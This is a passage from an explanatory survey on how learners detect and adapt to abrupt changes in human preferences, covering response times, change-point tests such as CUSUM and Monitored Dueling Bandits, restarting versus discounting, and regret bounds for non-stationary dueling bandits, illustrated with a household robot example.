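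The best evidence that preferences changed is the way error grew over time. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on all the later ones. Constant noise would make the model equally inaccurate at every later date. But for the group that was unstable on both measures, error rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was significant for models trained on session 1, 3 or 4 and narrowly missed significance for session 2. It was only a few percentage points, however, and increasing boredom could also explain it, so it doesn't prove that anyone's values changed.

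The study spans two weeks at most, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. It also wasn't designed to find single abrupt reversals, and its summary measures can hide them. Someone who sees a scenario ten times and changes their answer once, after the fifth, has a response stability of 0.5, the same as someone who answers by tossing a coin. Over five sessions, a person whose weights reverse once could score 1, 1, −1 and 1 for model stability, which gives the same total of 2 as scoring 0.5 every time.

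The repeated scenarios offer a way to tell a changed preference from a noisy answer. Preferences are unlikely to change within a session of about 22 minutes, so disagreement between two answers from the same session mostly reflects noise. If a person always chooses patient A with probability 0.9, two of their answers will disagree 18% of the time, whether they come from the same session or different ones. If that probability drops to 0.1 between two sessions, answers from the same session will still disagree 18% of the time, but answers from before and after the change will disagree 82% of the time. A household robot could make the same comparison by occasionally repeating a question on the same evening and again a week later.

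### The wrong remedy can make things worse

Keswani and colleagues point out that giving recent answers more weight suits cases where people's preferences have really changed, while noise-robust training suits cases where their answers are merely inconsistent. Marta's robot illustrates the consequences of using the wrong method.

A simple noise-robust learner pools all the answers but assumes that a fixed share of them, say 10%, are mistakes. If Marta has tapped the fast route 180 times out of 200, the learner infers that she always wanted it and that her 20 taps on the careful route were errors. In her next 20 answers, she might tap the fast route only twice because her preference has reversed, or ten times because she is exhausted and tapping at random.

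| The last 20 answers | Estimate with discounting at 0.95 | Estimate with pooling and 10% assumed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| She has reversed | Falls from 90% to 39% in favour of speed | Falls from 100% to 91% |
| She is exhausted | Falls from 90% to 64% | Falls from 100% to 95% |

After a real reversal, discounting switches the robot to the careful route, while the noise-robust learner treats most of the new answers as noise. The noise-robust learner assigns the old preference an even higher probability than the 83% from plain pooling, and it needs just as many answers as pooling to reverse its estimate. When Marta is only exhausted, the noise-robust estimate barely changes, while discounting discards much of what the robot had learned about a preference she still has.

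Real noise is also less uniform than this learner assumes. *CleanRM* (2026), a paper on training reward models from unreliable feedback, notes that standard methods for removing noise generally assume the same error rate for every answer. Annotators will probably agree that a reply that ignores a clear instruction is worse, but may well disagree about how best to comfort someone. A reversal violates the assumption more severely, because all the conflicting answers come after one date.

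### What response times add

A learner can record how long a person takes to choose, as well as what they choose. The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, treats a choice as a random walk in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. A larger reward gap pushes the walk towards the boundary faster, so stronger preferences produce quicker answers. Without the times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews the evidence linking response time to preference strength, including findings that people use response times to judge how strongly someone else prefers an option.

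For a reward gap Δ, with z = +1 for one choice and −1 for the other, the version in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

At a gap of 2.2, the average time is 0.18 in the model's units. If the person is indifferent, it is 0.25.

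The average response time depends on the size of the gap but not its sign, so if Marta goes from +2.2 to −2.2, she will answer as quickly as before. Choice and time are also independent in the model once the gap and the boundary are fixed, so a quick careful tap is no better evidence of a full reversal than a slow one. Response times can, however, distinguish a reversal from a loss of interest. If her careful taps are slow, she may no longer care much which route the robot takes.

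This fits a result from the kidney studies. On the controversial questions in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, answers that went against a person's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for usual answers. This is probably because people who found a question hard to decide were both slower and less consistent.

A slow answer can have causes other than a weak preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) separates the strength of a preference from the person's caution, which sets how far away the boundary is, and from the time they need to take in the question. The choices help distinguish caution from a weak preference because, in this model, both slow the answers, but greater caution makes them more consistent and a weaker preference makes them less consistent. When someone compares two long chatbot replies, reading probably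 takes up most of the time, so the effect of preference strength may be much harder to detect.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that choices alone are not enough for one kind of model, a transformer with a single layer of linear attention (a simplified form of the architecture behind language models) and parameters that stay fixed after training. The theorem shows only that such a model's predictions stay wrong for some populations and some people. The paper's introduction presents the result more broadly, as a general impossibility even with unlimited data.

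The proof uses a single feature. The model averages a person's answers and multiplies the average by a constant it learned in training. With unlimited data, the average for a person with a gap of Δ is tanh(Δ/2), so the constant would have to be 2.16 to recover a gap of 1 and 5.07 to recover a gap of 5. No single constant recovers both gaps, so the model must get at least one of them wrong. In the proof's example, the constant is below 6, so the model predicts a gap below 6 for a person whose gap is 8. It still picks the right option, but its predicted probability is at most 0.9975 instead of 0.9997.

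The information is in the answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that learning a reward from choices alone amounts to logistic regression, which easily undoes the curve. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a learner from following Marta's reversal from her taps alone, provided it can refit its estimate.

In experiments with simulated people, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for a type absent from training, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, for familiar types. Another test used data from 42 real people choosing between foods. Given 16 earlier choices by someone from an unfamiliar group, GPT-2 predicted further choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. These tests involved new people rather than people whose preferences had changed. To use the method after a change, a learner would still have to decide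 which of Marta's answers are recent enough to include.

Response times can also reveal that a record mixes different preferences. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) study anonymous annotators who each give a single answer. If half of the annotators have a gap of +3 and half a gap of −1, the average gap is 1. But they choose the first option 61% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives a gap of only 0.45. Echenique and colleagues prove that response times can be used to recover the true average if all annotators have the same decision boundary.

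For someone whose preference has reversed, the average of the old and new preferences isn't much use. If a dataset doesn't record when people answered, response times could still help. Someone whose preference gap switched from +2.2 to −2.2 halfway through would choose each option half the time, just like someone who was indifferent, but would answer about 27% faster. For a switch from +1 to −1, the difference is only 8% and would take hundreds of answers to detect. If the dates are available, the order of the answers shows the reversal much more clearly. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would be easy.

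### Asking what changed

If Marta explained her tap, the robot could tell a changed preference from a mistake faster than with any of these statistics. It should ignore the tap if she says "Sorry, wrong button", but learn from it if she says "go the long way now that the baby is here". Her explanation can also show which part of her preference has changed, so that the robot can keep the rest.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, combine speech with physical corrections. Suppose someone in a semi-autonomous car steers away from some traffic cones and towards a puddle. They might want to avoid the cones, change lanes or even drive closer to puddles, and the movement fits all three. If they also say "stay away from the cones", a language model marks which features the remark is about, estimates how their weights should shift, and gives its confidence in each estimate. The update for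 feature i is

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i \sigma_i^2 + 1},$$

where ΔΦᵢ is how much the physical correction changed the feature, μᵢ is the shift that the language model proposes, σᵢ² is larger when the language model is less sure, and Λᵢ sets how strongly the old weight resists change. Λᵢ is low for the features that the remark is about and high for the others. With Λᵢ = 1 and σᵢ² = 0.1, the new weight moves by 0.91 of the proposed shift plus 0.09 of the physical change. With σᵢ² = 10, these shares swap. With Λᵢ = 100, the weight hardly moves at all.

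In simulated driving past a cone and a puddle, the system that used both language and physical corrections had an error of 0.08 in the learned weights, compared with 0.59 for a system that used only physical corrections. Real people gave less precise instructions, such as "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any single feature. In a study with 15 non-experts, the errors were 0.46 with both kinds of input, 0.58 with physical corrections alone and 0.57 with language alone. Some people contradicted themselves, including one who told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

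The study doesn't test sudden change. Abi Nader and colleagues assumed that preferences stay fixed within each episode, and they showed participants which behaviour to teach. The update should still work for someone whose preferences change, because Λᵢ depends on the latest remark rather than on the number of earlier answers. A year of answers in favour of speed would not weaken a later correction, but it also would not reduce the damage from a misunderstood remark.

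People's accounts of their own preferences aren't always reliable either. At the end of the larger kidney study, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers had relied on only a few features but reported that more had mattered. A robot that asks Marta what has changed should therefore check her explanation against her next few choices.

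## Detecting a change from comparisons

If Marta doesn't explain her careful taps, the robot can respond in two ways. It can gradually give new answers more weight than old ones, as discounting does, without deciding whether her preferences have changed. Or it can test for a change and, if the test signals one, discard the old answers and start learning again. Kolpaczki and colleagues call the first approach passively adaptive and the second actively adaptive.

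Passive adaptation can work well when feedback is plentiful. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a language model kept training on a user's replies. After 250 interactions, the experimenters inverted the user's assigned preference, for example from concise and casual answers to detailed and professional ones. The model reversed its behaviour without any test for a change. But a passive learner that forgets at a constant rate loses precision during long stable periods. A learner with a test can keep all its feedback until the test detects a change, though the test may be late or wrong.

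### Detection delay and false alarms

*Detection delay* is the number of answers between a change and the alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm when preferences haven't changed. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definitions. With C for the time of the change and Γ for the time of the alarm, they are

$$\text{delay} = \sup_{c}\, \mathbb{E}[\Gamma - C \mid \Gamma \ge C,\ C = c], \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\Gamma \mid \text{no change}]}.$$

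So the delay is an average, calculated for the worst possible timing of the change. A false-alarm rate of 1/1,000 means that if preferences never change, the first false alarm comes after 1,000 answers on average.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a test that Page proposed in 1954. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, as in the previous section, but never lets the total fall below zero:

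$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_t \text{ reaches } h.$$

To detect a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 in Marta's chance of tapping the fast route, the robot adds 2.2 to the total for each careful tap and subtracts 2.2 for each fast tap. Because the total cannot fall below zero, it is at or near zero when her preference changes, however long the history. Without that floor, the total would keep falling while her preference was stable, and the robot would recover as slowly as the Bayesian learner with only two hypotheses.

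A higher threshold h means fewer false alarms and a longer delay:

| Careful taps needed, net of fast ones | Threshold h | Average answers between false alarms | Average delay in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 1,020 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 9,220 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 83,030 | 6.1 |

Each extra tap makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds 1.25 answers of delay. Reducing false alarms adds more delay when preferences are mild. The robot needs about 45 answers to detect a move from 0.6 to 0.4 with a false alarm about every 1,200 answers. Alegre and colleagues explain that, in general, a threshold of |log α| keeps the false-alarm rate below α, and the delay is roughly |log α| divided by the average evidence per answer.

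These figures assume that the robot knows both probabilities. It can estimate the old one, but it has to allow for many possible new ones. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) runs one total for an increase and another for a decrease. The generalised likelihood ratio test goes further and tries every place where the history might split. For a split after k of n answers, it computes

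$$\mathrm{GLR}_k = k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\, \hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\, \hat\mu_{1:n}),$$

where the μ̂ are the shares of fast taps in each part and in the whole, and kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. If Marta taps the fast route 18 times in 20 and then 2 times in 20, the split between the two batches scores 14.7. If she goes from 12 to 8, it scores only 0.8. The test raises an alarm when any split scores above a threshold, so it doesn't need to know the new preference in advance.

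An ordinary significance test can't replace these methods, because a robot that monitors Marta would repeat it after every answer, and repeated testing can produce many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored language models that grade other models' output and repeated a test at the 5% level after each new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

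Li's alternative starts a running product at 1 and multiplies it by a factor for each observation. If the factor averages at most 1 while nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 without a change is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Marta's likelihood ratio meets this condition, because its average before a change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. But the product of her ratios shrinks towards zero during a long stable period, which delays detection later. CUSUM's floor prevents this, though it also means that a false alarm will eventually occur.

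### A window for every pair

Monitored Dueling Bandits, or MDB, is Kolpaczki and colleagues' method for detecting changes from comparisons. It works like this:

1. MDB creates an empty window for each pair of options, with room for the latest w answers about that pair.
2. In most rounds, an ordinary dueling-bandit algorithm picks the pair to offer and learns from the answer. This algorithm assumes fixed preferences.
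3. In a reserved share of rounds, MDB works through all the pairs in a fixed order and puts each answer in the window for that pair.
4. Once a window is full, MDB counts one option's wins in the older half and in the newer half.
5. If the two counts differ by more than a threshold b for any pair, MDB empties every window and resets the algorithm to its starting state.

MDB uses the reserved rounds to keep querying pairs that seem settled, which solves the problem with active querying. Answers to the ordinary algorithm's queries never enter the windows, so a change in which pairs it selects can't cause an alarm.

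For example, the test might use a window of 40 comparisons and a threshold of 10. If Marta's chance of tapping the fast route drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in the middle of the window, the expected counts are 18 wins for the fast route in the older half and 2 in the newer half. The difference of 16 is well above the threshold, and the test catches the change 99.5% of the time. If her chance drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected counts are 12 and 8. The difference of 4 is below the threshold, and the test catches the change only about 2% of the time, when response noise pushes the difference above 10.

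A threshold of 3 would detect the milder change just over half the time. But if Marta had no preference between two options and that never changed, the same threshold would raise a false alarm in 27% of checks. With a threshold of 10, the false alarm rate falls to 0.07%. False alarms are most likely when she has no preference between the options, because her answers vary most then.

MDB's main drawback is how many questions it asks. Ten options make 45 pairs, so filling a window of 40 comparisons for each pair takes 45 × 40 = 1,800 comparisons. At one question a day, these alone would take Marta almost five years. Only the reserved rounds count towards the windows, so if they make up a tenth of the total, she has to answer 18,000 questions before every window is full.

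Detection is slow even after that. In the larger example, the difference passes 10 about 13 answers after the change. If only one pair has changed, MDB must go through all 45 pairs about 13 times, which takes nearly 600 reserved comparisons. A change that affects many pairs would probably trigger an alarm sooner. An alarm empties the windows, so no pair can raise another until it has 40 new answers.

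The settings that come with a proof are more demanding still. Kolpaczki and colleagues bound the chance of a false alarm within T rounds by

$$2T \exp\!\left(-\frac{2b^2}{w}\right).$$

With w = 40 and b = 10, this bound exceeds 1 after about 75 rounds, which makes it uninformative. One of the paper's simulated scenarios has five options, ten stable segments and a million rounds. At each change point, at least one winning probability changes by 0.6 or more. For this scenario, the paper's formulas give a window of 424 answers per pair and a threshold of about 63. Using them also requires knowing the number of rounds and segments in advance. This might suit a large website that pools many visitors' answers, but not a household robot.

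### Testing fewer pairs

DETECT, another method from Kolpaczki and colleagues, tests only the pairs that include the option it currently rates best. With ten options, it needs nine windows instead of 45, or 360 answers instead of 1,800. These pairs are enough to detect when another option becomes the best, because the previous best option must then start losing to it. DETECT can miss changes among the other options, but these don't affect which option it should choose now. It may also miss an important change if it has rated the wrong option best.

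DETECT alternates between two phases. An ordinary algorithm first looks for the best option over a fixed number of rounds. DETECT then offers that option alongside each of the others until a window raises an alarm, and returns to the first phase. It counts no loss when an offer includes the best option, a measure Kolpaczki and colleagues call *weak regret*. This makes sense if Marta can take whichever option she prefers, but less so if she has to watch a clip of a bad route every time.

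A reward model could reduce the number of test questions further. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, ten rewards have only nine independent differences, so many of MDB's 45 windows carry overlapping information. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies options whose average reward depends on a weighted sum of features. It shows that the learner can test a small set of options that together cover every independent direction of the feature space, so four options are enough when there are four features.

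Their setting uses rewards for single options, not duels. But a Bradley-Terry answer has the same form as one of their models if we treat the difference in features between two clips as an option. The robot could therefore monitor four well-chosen pairs with 160 answers, in windows of 40. If the pairs were poorly chosen, some changes would be hard to detect because the answers might shift only slightly.

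Gerogiannis and colleagues also warn that a guarantee doesn't make a detector useful. They report that the thresholds prescribed for MASTER, a prominent earlier method, prevent it from detecting changes over periods of practical length. Their own framework, much like MDB, combines a detector, a schedule of forced tests and any learner designed for fixed preferences. In their experiments, using the learner to find which options to test shortened the detection delay compared with testing them in a fixed order.

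### Recovering without a test

Beat the Winner Reset adapts to changes without testing for them. It keeps one option as the incumbent and puts the others in a queue. The incumbent faces the option at the front of the queue until one of them reaches a required number of wins. The winner becomes the incumbent and the loser goes to the back of the queue. In an incumbent's c-th round in a row, the required number is

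$$\ell_c = \left\lceil \frac{2 + \log\big(c(c+1)\big)}{4\Delta^2} - \frac12 \right\rceil,$$

where Δ is how far the best option's chance of winning exceeds one half against its closest rival. If that chance is 0.9, Δ is 0.4. The required number is then 4 wins in the first round, 10 in the tenth and 18 in the hundredth. The longer rounds protect an established favourite from a run of unlucky answers.

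Suppose the fast route is in its hundredth round as incumbent when Marta reverses her preference. When the careful route's turn comes, it needs 18 wins, which takes about 20 comparisons if she picks it nine times in ten. The round count then returns to 1, so the next rounds are short and the algorithm can quickly compare the new incumbent with the other options. The older algorithm, Beat the Winner, never resets its count and requires one more win each round. Its hundredth round therefore takes about 100 wins, and it takes longer to adapt to each later change.

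The queue can still delay recovery. With ten options, eight others might be ahead of the careful route. If the fast route still beats them all, those rounds take about 160 comparisons before the careful route gets its turn. The algorithm doesn't require the number of changes or the running time in advance, but its formula depends on Δ, which a robot would have to guess. It also never stops requesting comparisons, since every round is a new contest.

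Kolpaczki and colleagues tested their algorithms on 500 random simulated problems per scenario, each with evenly spaced changes that always replaced the best option. Beat the Winner Reset and DETECT accumulated less regret than Beat the Winner, which lost more after each successive change. MDB did better than an algorithm that assumes fixed preferences and better than DEX3.S, an earlier method designed for preferences that change. The simulations ran for up to a million rounds, and the main comparisons didn't include a learner that discounts old answers.

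### Comparing successive beliefs

A learner with many reward parameters can look for a change in its beliefs instead of in the answers about each pair. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) does this for a robot that watches a human teammate. The robot estimates the person's reward parameters from short windows of behaviour and updates its belief with each estimate. It flags a change of intent when consecutive beliefs differ sharply.

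The short windows matter because one answer barely moves an estimate based on 200 earlier ones, so two successive beliefs based on Marta's whole history would look almost identical. Beliefs based on separate batches of 20 answers would differ much more. If the robot started with no opinion each time, it would estimate 86% for speed after 18 fast taps in one batch and 14% after 2 in the next.

Shorter windows also make the beliefs noisier, so a learner must balance delay against false alarms too. In a simulated environment, Hughes and colleagues found that their method could track changing rewards and identify changes of intent, and that a robot could use it to improve its team's performance. They inferred preferences from the person's actions, so the results don't show how well the method would work with comparisons.

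### Change-point methods for human feedback

Researchers have developed few change-point tests for human comparisons, and the work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns other kinds of feedback. In the closest match, *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022) look for change points in a complete record of Bradley-Terry comparisons. They knew of one earlier study, from 2010, that had tried CUSUM on such data, without theoretical guarantees.

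The method divides the record of comparisons into segments, fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each, and adds a penalty for every segment. It chooses the division with the lowest sum of losses and penalties. Suppose Marta chooses the fast route in 90 of her first 100 answers and 10 of the next 100. A single model has a loss of 138.6, while separate models for each set of 100 have a combined loss of 65.0. The method therefore splits the record if the penalty for an extra segment is less than 73.6.

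When any pair of options can come up, the amount of data this method needs to detect a change of a given size grows with the square of the number of options. Twenty options need about four times as much data as ten. The method also searches data that has already been collected, so it is better suited to cleaning an old dataset than to warning a robot that its owner's preferences have just changed.

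Among recent systems that learn from feedback, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's comes closest to using a detector. For each user, it keeps a running average of how far its predictions are from the user's ratings, with 70% of the weight on the latest error. They describe the detection delay as one interaction, meaning that the average reaches at least half its new level after one bad prediction. A single careless rating could have the same effect.

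The system can tolerate false alarms because each alarm adds only a little uncertainty about the kind of response the system misjudged. Alarms occurred in about 40% of interactions, so the detector would be useless if each one deleted the user's history.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay directly, using simulated students who complained in words when they disliked the teaching. At a random point in each lesson, the student switched between wanting explanations and wanting questions, without announcing it. The tutor used each reply to choose between two teaching styles. It picked the newly preferred style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of lessons and at a later turn in another 26.4%. Across these two groups, the extra delay averaged 0.65 turns.

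That average leaves out 338 of the 1,000 lessons, in which the tutor never picked the new style after the switch. Some switches came near the end of a lesson, which left the tutor few chances to do so. The tutor also missed more switches towards explanations (225 of 500) than towards questions (113 of 500). Any reported delay should therefore come with the share of changes that the system missed.

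Li's method for monitoring automatic judges could also be useful for human comparisons. The system regularly asks the current judge to grade a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. Since the examples never change, a shift in the grades must come from the judge. In all 60 runs, the system detected a switch to a different version of the judge and never attributed the change to the product being graded. A robot could repeat a few fixed questions to Marta. A change in her answers couldn't come from a change in the clips, though it could still come from tiredness or a new context.

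### Restarting against discounting

After one large, clean change, a restart is usually better than discounting. Suppose Marta's chance of tapping the fast route drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after a long history. One robot discounts her answers at 0.95. The other detects the change after four answers and refits its model using only the answers since the change. The table shows each robot's expected estimate of that chance, which should be 10%.

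| New answers | Discounting: estimate | Discounting: standard error | Restart: estimate | Restart: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 5 points | 10% | 15 points |
| 14 | 49% | 5 points | 10% | 8 points |
| 40 | 20% | 5 points | 10% | 5 points |
| 200 | 10% | 5 points | 10% | 2 points |

Restarting from the moment preferences changed keeps all the answers given since then and discards the earlier ones, but it requires knowing when the change happened. MDB restarts from the alarm instead, so it also discards the answers that revealed the change. With CUSUM, the robot can keep those answers by restarting from the last time the total was zero, which is a natural estimate of the change point.

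A false alarm makes the robot discard all the answers it has collected. Suppose Marta has given 2,000 answers about a mild preference of 0.6, and the robot restarts even though her preference hasn't changed. The standard error was 1 percentage point before the restart, and it is 11 points after she has given 20 new answers. There is a 13% chance that most of those 20 answers favour the wrong option. However, after 39 new answers the robot is as precise as discounting at 0.95 ever makes it, and it keeps improving. If answers come quickly, an occasional false alarm may therefore do less harm than permanent discounting. At one answer a day, though, collecting 39 answers takes more than five weeks.

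A missed change can do more damage. The window of 40 with a threshold of 10 almost always misses a move from 0.6 to 0.4. A robot that relies on that test alone keeps combining old and new answers, so after a long history it recovers far more slowly than one that discounts old answers. A missed change can also interfere with the next test. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that the learner's baseline then becomes a mixture of old preferences. If Marta moves from 0.9 to 0.1 unnoticed and later returns to 0.9, a baseline of 0.5 makes her return look like a change of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

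Gerogiannis and colleagues provide the broadest experimental support for restarting. Their method outperformed discounting, sliding windows and scheduled restarts in nine kinds of bandit problem, with synthetic and real-world data, but none involved comparisons between two options. In Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's test with half the users' ratings inverted, a restarting learner finished 2 points behind selective forgetting. A full restart is wasteful there because it discards a lot of evidence that is still valid.

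A learner could also restart only for the preferences that appear to have changed. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives rules for monitoring many streams of data at once and reporting which have changed, while limiting false reports. Marta's robot could treat the answers about each pair as a stream and discard only those for pairs reported as changed. It would then keep her answers about tablecloths when she changes her mind about routes.

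The robot can combine methods. It could discount old answers slowly, with a factor of 0.99, to follow mild changes, and use CUSUM to restart after large ones. It should save the old reward model when it restarts. If Marta's next 20 answers fit the old model better than the new one, the alarm was probably false and the robot can restore the old model.

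## How closely any learner can follow changing preferences

No matter how the robot combines these methods, it will sometimes take the wrong route after preferences change, because it needs several noisy answers to detect the change. Theorists have worked out how small the total loss can be, mostly for the dueling bandit with a fixed set of options.

### Two ways to measure the loss

An option's *margin* over another is its chance of being chosen over it, minus one half. If Marta picks the fast route nine times in ten, its margin over the careful route is 0.4. The loss in a round is a benchmark option's average margin over the two options the learner offers. The learner may offer the same option twice. It learns nothing from that round, but its loss is zero if the option is the best.

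*Dynamic regret* uses the best option of each round as the benchmark. If gₜ(a) is the margin by which the best option of round t beats option a, and the learner offers aₜ and bₜ, then

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \frac12 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g_t(a_t) + g_t(b_t)\big).$$

*Static regret* adds up the margins over all T rounds against one fixed option, chosen to make the sum largest. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) explains the difference with two options and a single reversal halfway through. In a version with Marta's numbers, she prefers the fast route by a margin of 0.4 for 100 rounds, then the careful route by 0.4 for another 100.

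| What the robot offers | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| The fast route twice, in every round | 0 | 40 |
| One of each route, in every round | 0 | 40 |
| The best route twice, switching at the reversal | −40 | 0 |

The robot that never adapts has a static regret of zero, because either fixed route would have been right half the time. Its dynamic regret is 40, which is no better than that of a robot that learns nothing.

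Static regret is still useful when preferences change too often for any learner to follow, because matching the best fixed option may then be the best a learner can do. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026), which studies ordinary bandits, points out that methods built only for dynamic regret may sacrifice static regret.

### What the learner has to know in advance

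Response noise costs a learner something even when preferences never change. Over n rounds with K options, each option gets roughly n/K comparisons, which is enough to detect margins down to about √(K/n). The learner may keep offering an option that is worse by that much, at a total cost of about √(Kn). If the history instead consists of L stable segments of equal length, the learner pays this cost L times with n = T/L:

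$$L\sqrt{K\,T/L} = \sqrt{KLT}.$$

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved that a learner can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can beat it in the worst case. (L is strictly the number of changes plus one, though they and later researchers usually call it the number of changes.) In their worst case, each segment has a randomly chosen option that beats all the others by a small margin, so the learner has to search the options again after every change.

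The DEX3.S algorithm has two players, one choosing the first option in each pair and the other choosing the second, and each tries to win. Each player keeps a weight for every option and multiplies it by a larger factor when the option wins. Wins by rarely chosen options count for more because those options have fewer chances to win. After each round, every option also receives a small share of the total weight. Without that share, an option that had lost for a long time would have a negligible weight and would take about as long to recover as it had spent losing, much like Marta's careful route when the robot pools all her answers.

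DEX3.S must be given L, the number of changes, to reach the √(KLT) rate, because L determines how strongly it should react to each win. Monitored Dueling Bandits must also be given L. If L is unknown, the guarantee for DEX3.S worsens to L√(KT). Saha and Gupta also prove a guarantee in terms of a variation budget V, the total movement in the winning probabilities. The rate is (KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}, which is again the best possible, and the learner must be given V.

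A learner would rarely have this information. Kleine Buening and Saha gave the first method that doesn't need it, also called ANACONDA. It offers random pairs from a set of active options and drops an option once another has beaten it by a large enough total over some stretch of rounds. A dropped option might later become the best one, so the algorithm schedules *replays*, randomly timed periods in which all the options return. In the s-th round after the last restart, a replay of m rounds begins with probability 1/√(ms). After 100 rounds, that is 5% for a replay of 4 rounds and 1.25% for one of 64. Short replays take few rounds and are enough to detect large changes, but detecting small changes requires the longer, rarer ones. Once every option has proved bad at some point since the last restart, the algorithm restarts from scratch.

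Preference changes that leave the best option the same also don't weaken ANACONDA's guarantee. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example in which option 1 has a 0.55 probability of beating either option 2 or option 3 in every round, while options 2 and 3 take turns beating each other with certainty. The preferences change in every round, so √(KLT) exceeds the largest possible loss. But the best option never changes, so ANACONDA's guarantee is as good as it would be if the preferences were fixed.

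The table compares the rates for 10 options, 50,000 rounds and four changes, all important enough to count under every definition. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The largest possible loss is 25,000, because no margin exceeds one half.

| Algorithm | Needs to know | Changes that count | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX3.S | Number of changes | All | √(KLT) | 1,581 |
| DEX3.S, untuned | Nothing about changes | All | L√(KT) | 3,536 |
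| ANACONDA | Nothing about changes | Those of the best option | K√(LT) | 5,000 |
| METASWIFT | Nothing about changes | Significant shifts | √(KLT) | 1,581 |

ANACONDA does not need to know L, but its rate has a factor of K where the others have √K. When there are fewer relevant changes than options, its rate is therefore worse than that of the untuned DEX3.S. METASWIFT, a later algorithm, removes the extra factor, but only for preferences that meet two conditions.

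The rates describe worst cases, so algorithms with different rates can perform similarly in practice. In Saha and Gupta's simulations, an older method with only a static guarantee had nearly the same dynamic regret as DEX3.S. The simulated preferences changed by fairly small random amounts at each change point, so this was not a hard test of sudden reversals.

### Significant shifts

Some changes in which option is best matter very little. Two routes may be almost equally good, or Marta may reverse her preference for an afternoon and then go back. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) therefore count only *significant shifts*, a concept that Kleine Buening and Saha had brought to dueling bandits from work on ordinary bandits.

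An option a becomes costly between rounds u and v if its losses to the best option of each round add up to a large enough total:

$$\sum_{t=u}^{v} g_t(a) \;\ge\; \sqrt{K\,(v-u)}.$$

A significant shift happens once every option has incurred significant regret over some interval since the last significant shift, which leaves no safe choice. The intervals can differ between options. When Marta prefers the fast route by 0.4, the careful route incurs significant regret within 12 rounds, because its total regret of 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 exceeds the threshold of √(2 × 11) ≈ 4.7. After she reverses her preference, the fast route stays safe for 11 rounds and reaches significant regret in the twelfth, which completes the shift. A reversal that ended after five rounds would not count. If her margin of preference were 0.1, a reversal would have to last about 200 rounds to count.

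Counting only significant shifts gives a better guarantee because a learner loses little by missing the rest. As long as one option stays safe, a learner that sticks with it for n rounds loses less than √(Kn), which is about what it would lose to response noise even if preferences were fixed. Significant shifts never outnumber changes of the best option, so a bound based on them is at least as good and often much better. It also implies a bound for gradual drift that depends only on how much the current best option's chances move, and the learner doesn't have to know this amount.

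### A case that no learner can follow

Suk and Agarwal asked whether a learner could always achieve a dynamic regret of order √(KLT) with L counting only significant shifts. It can't, even with three options. Their proof uses two preference tables, in which the entry in row i and column j is the chance that option i beats option j:

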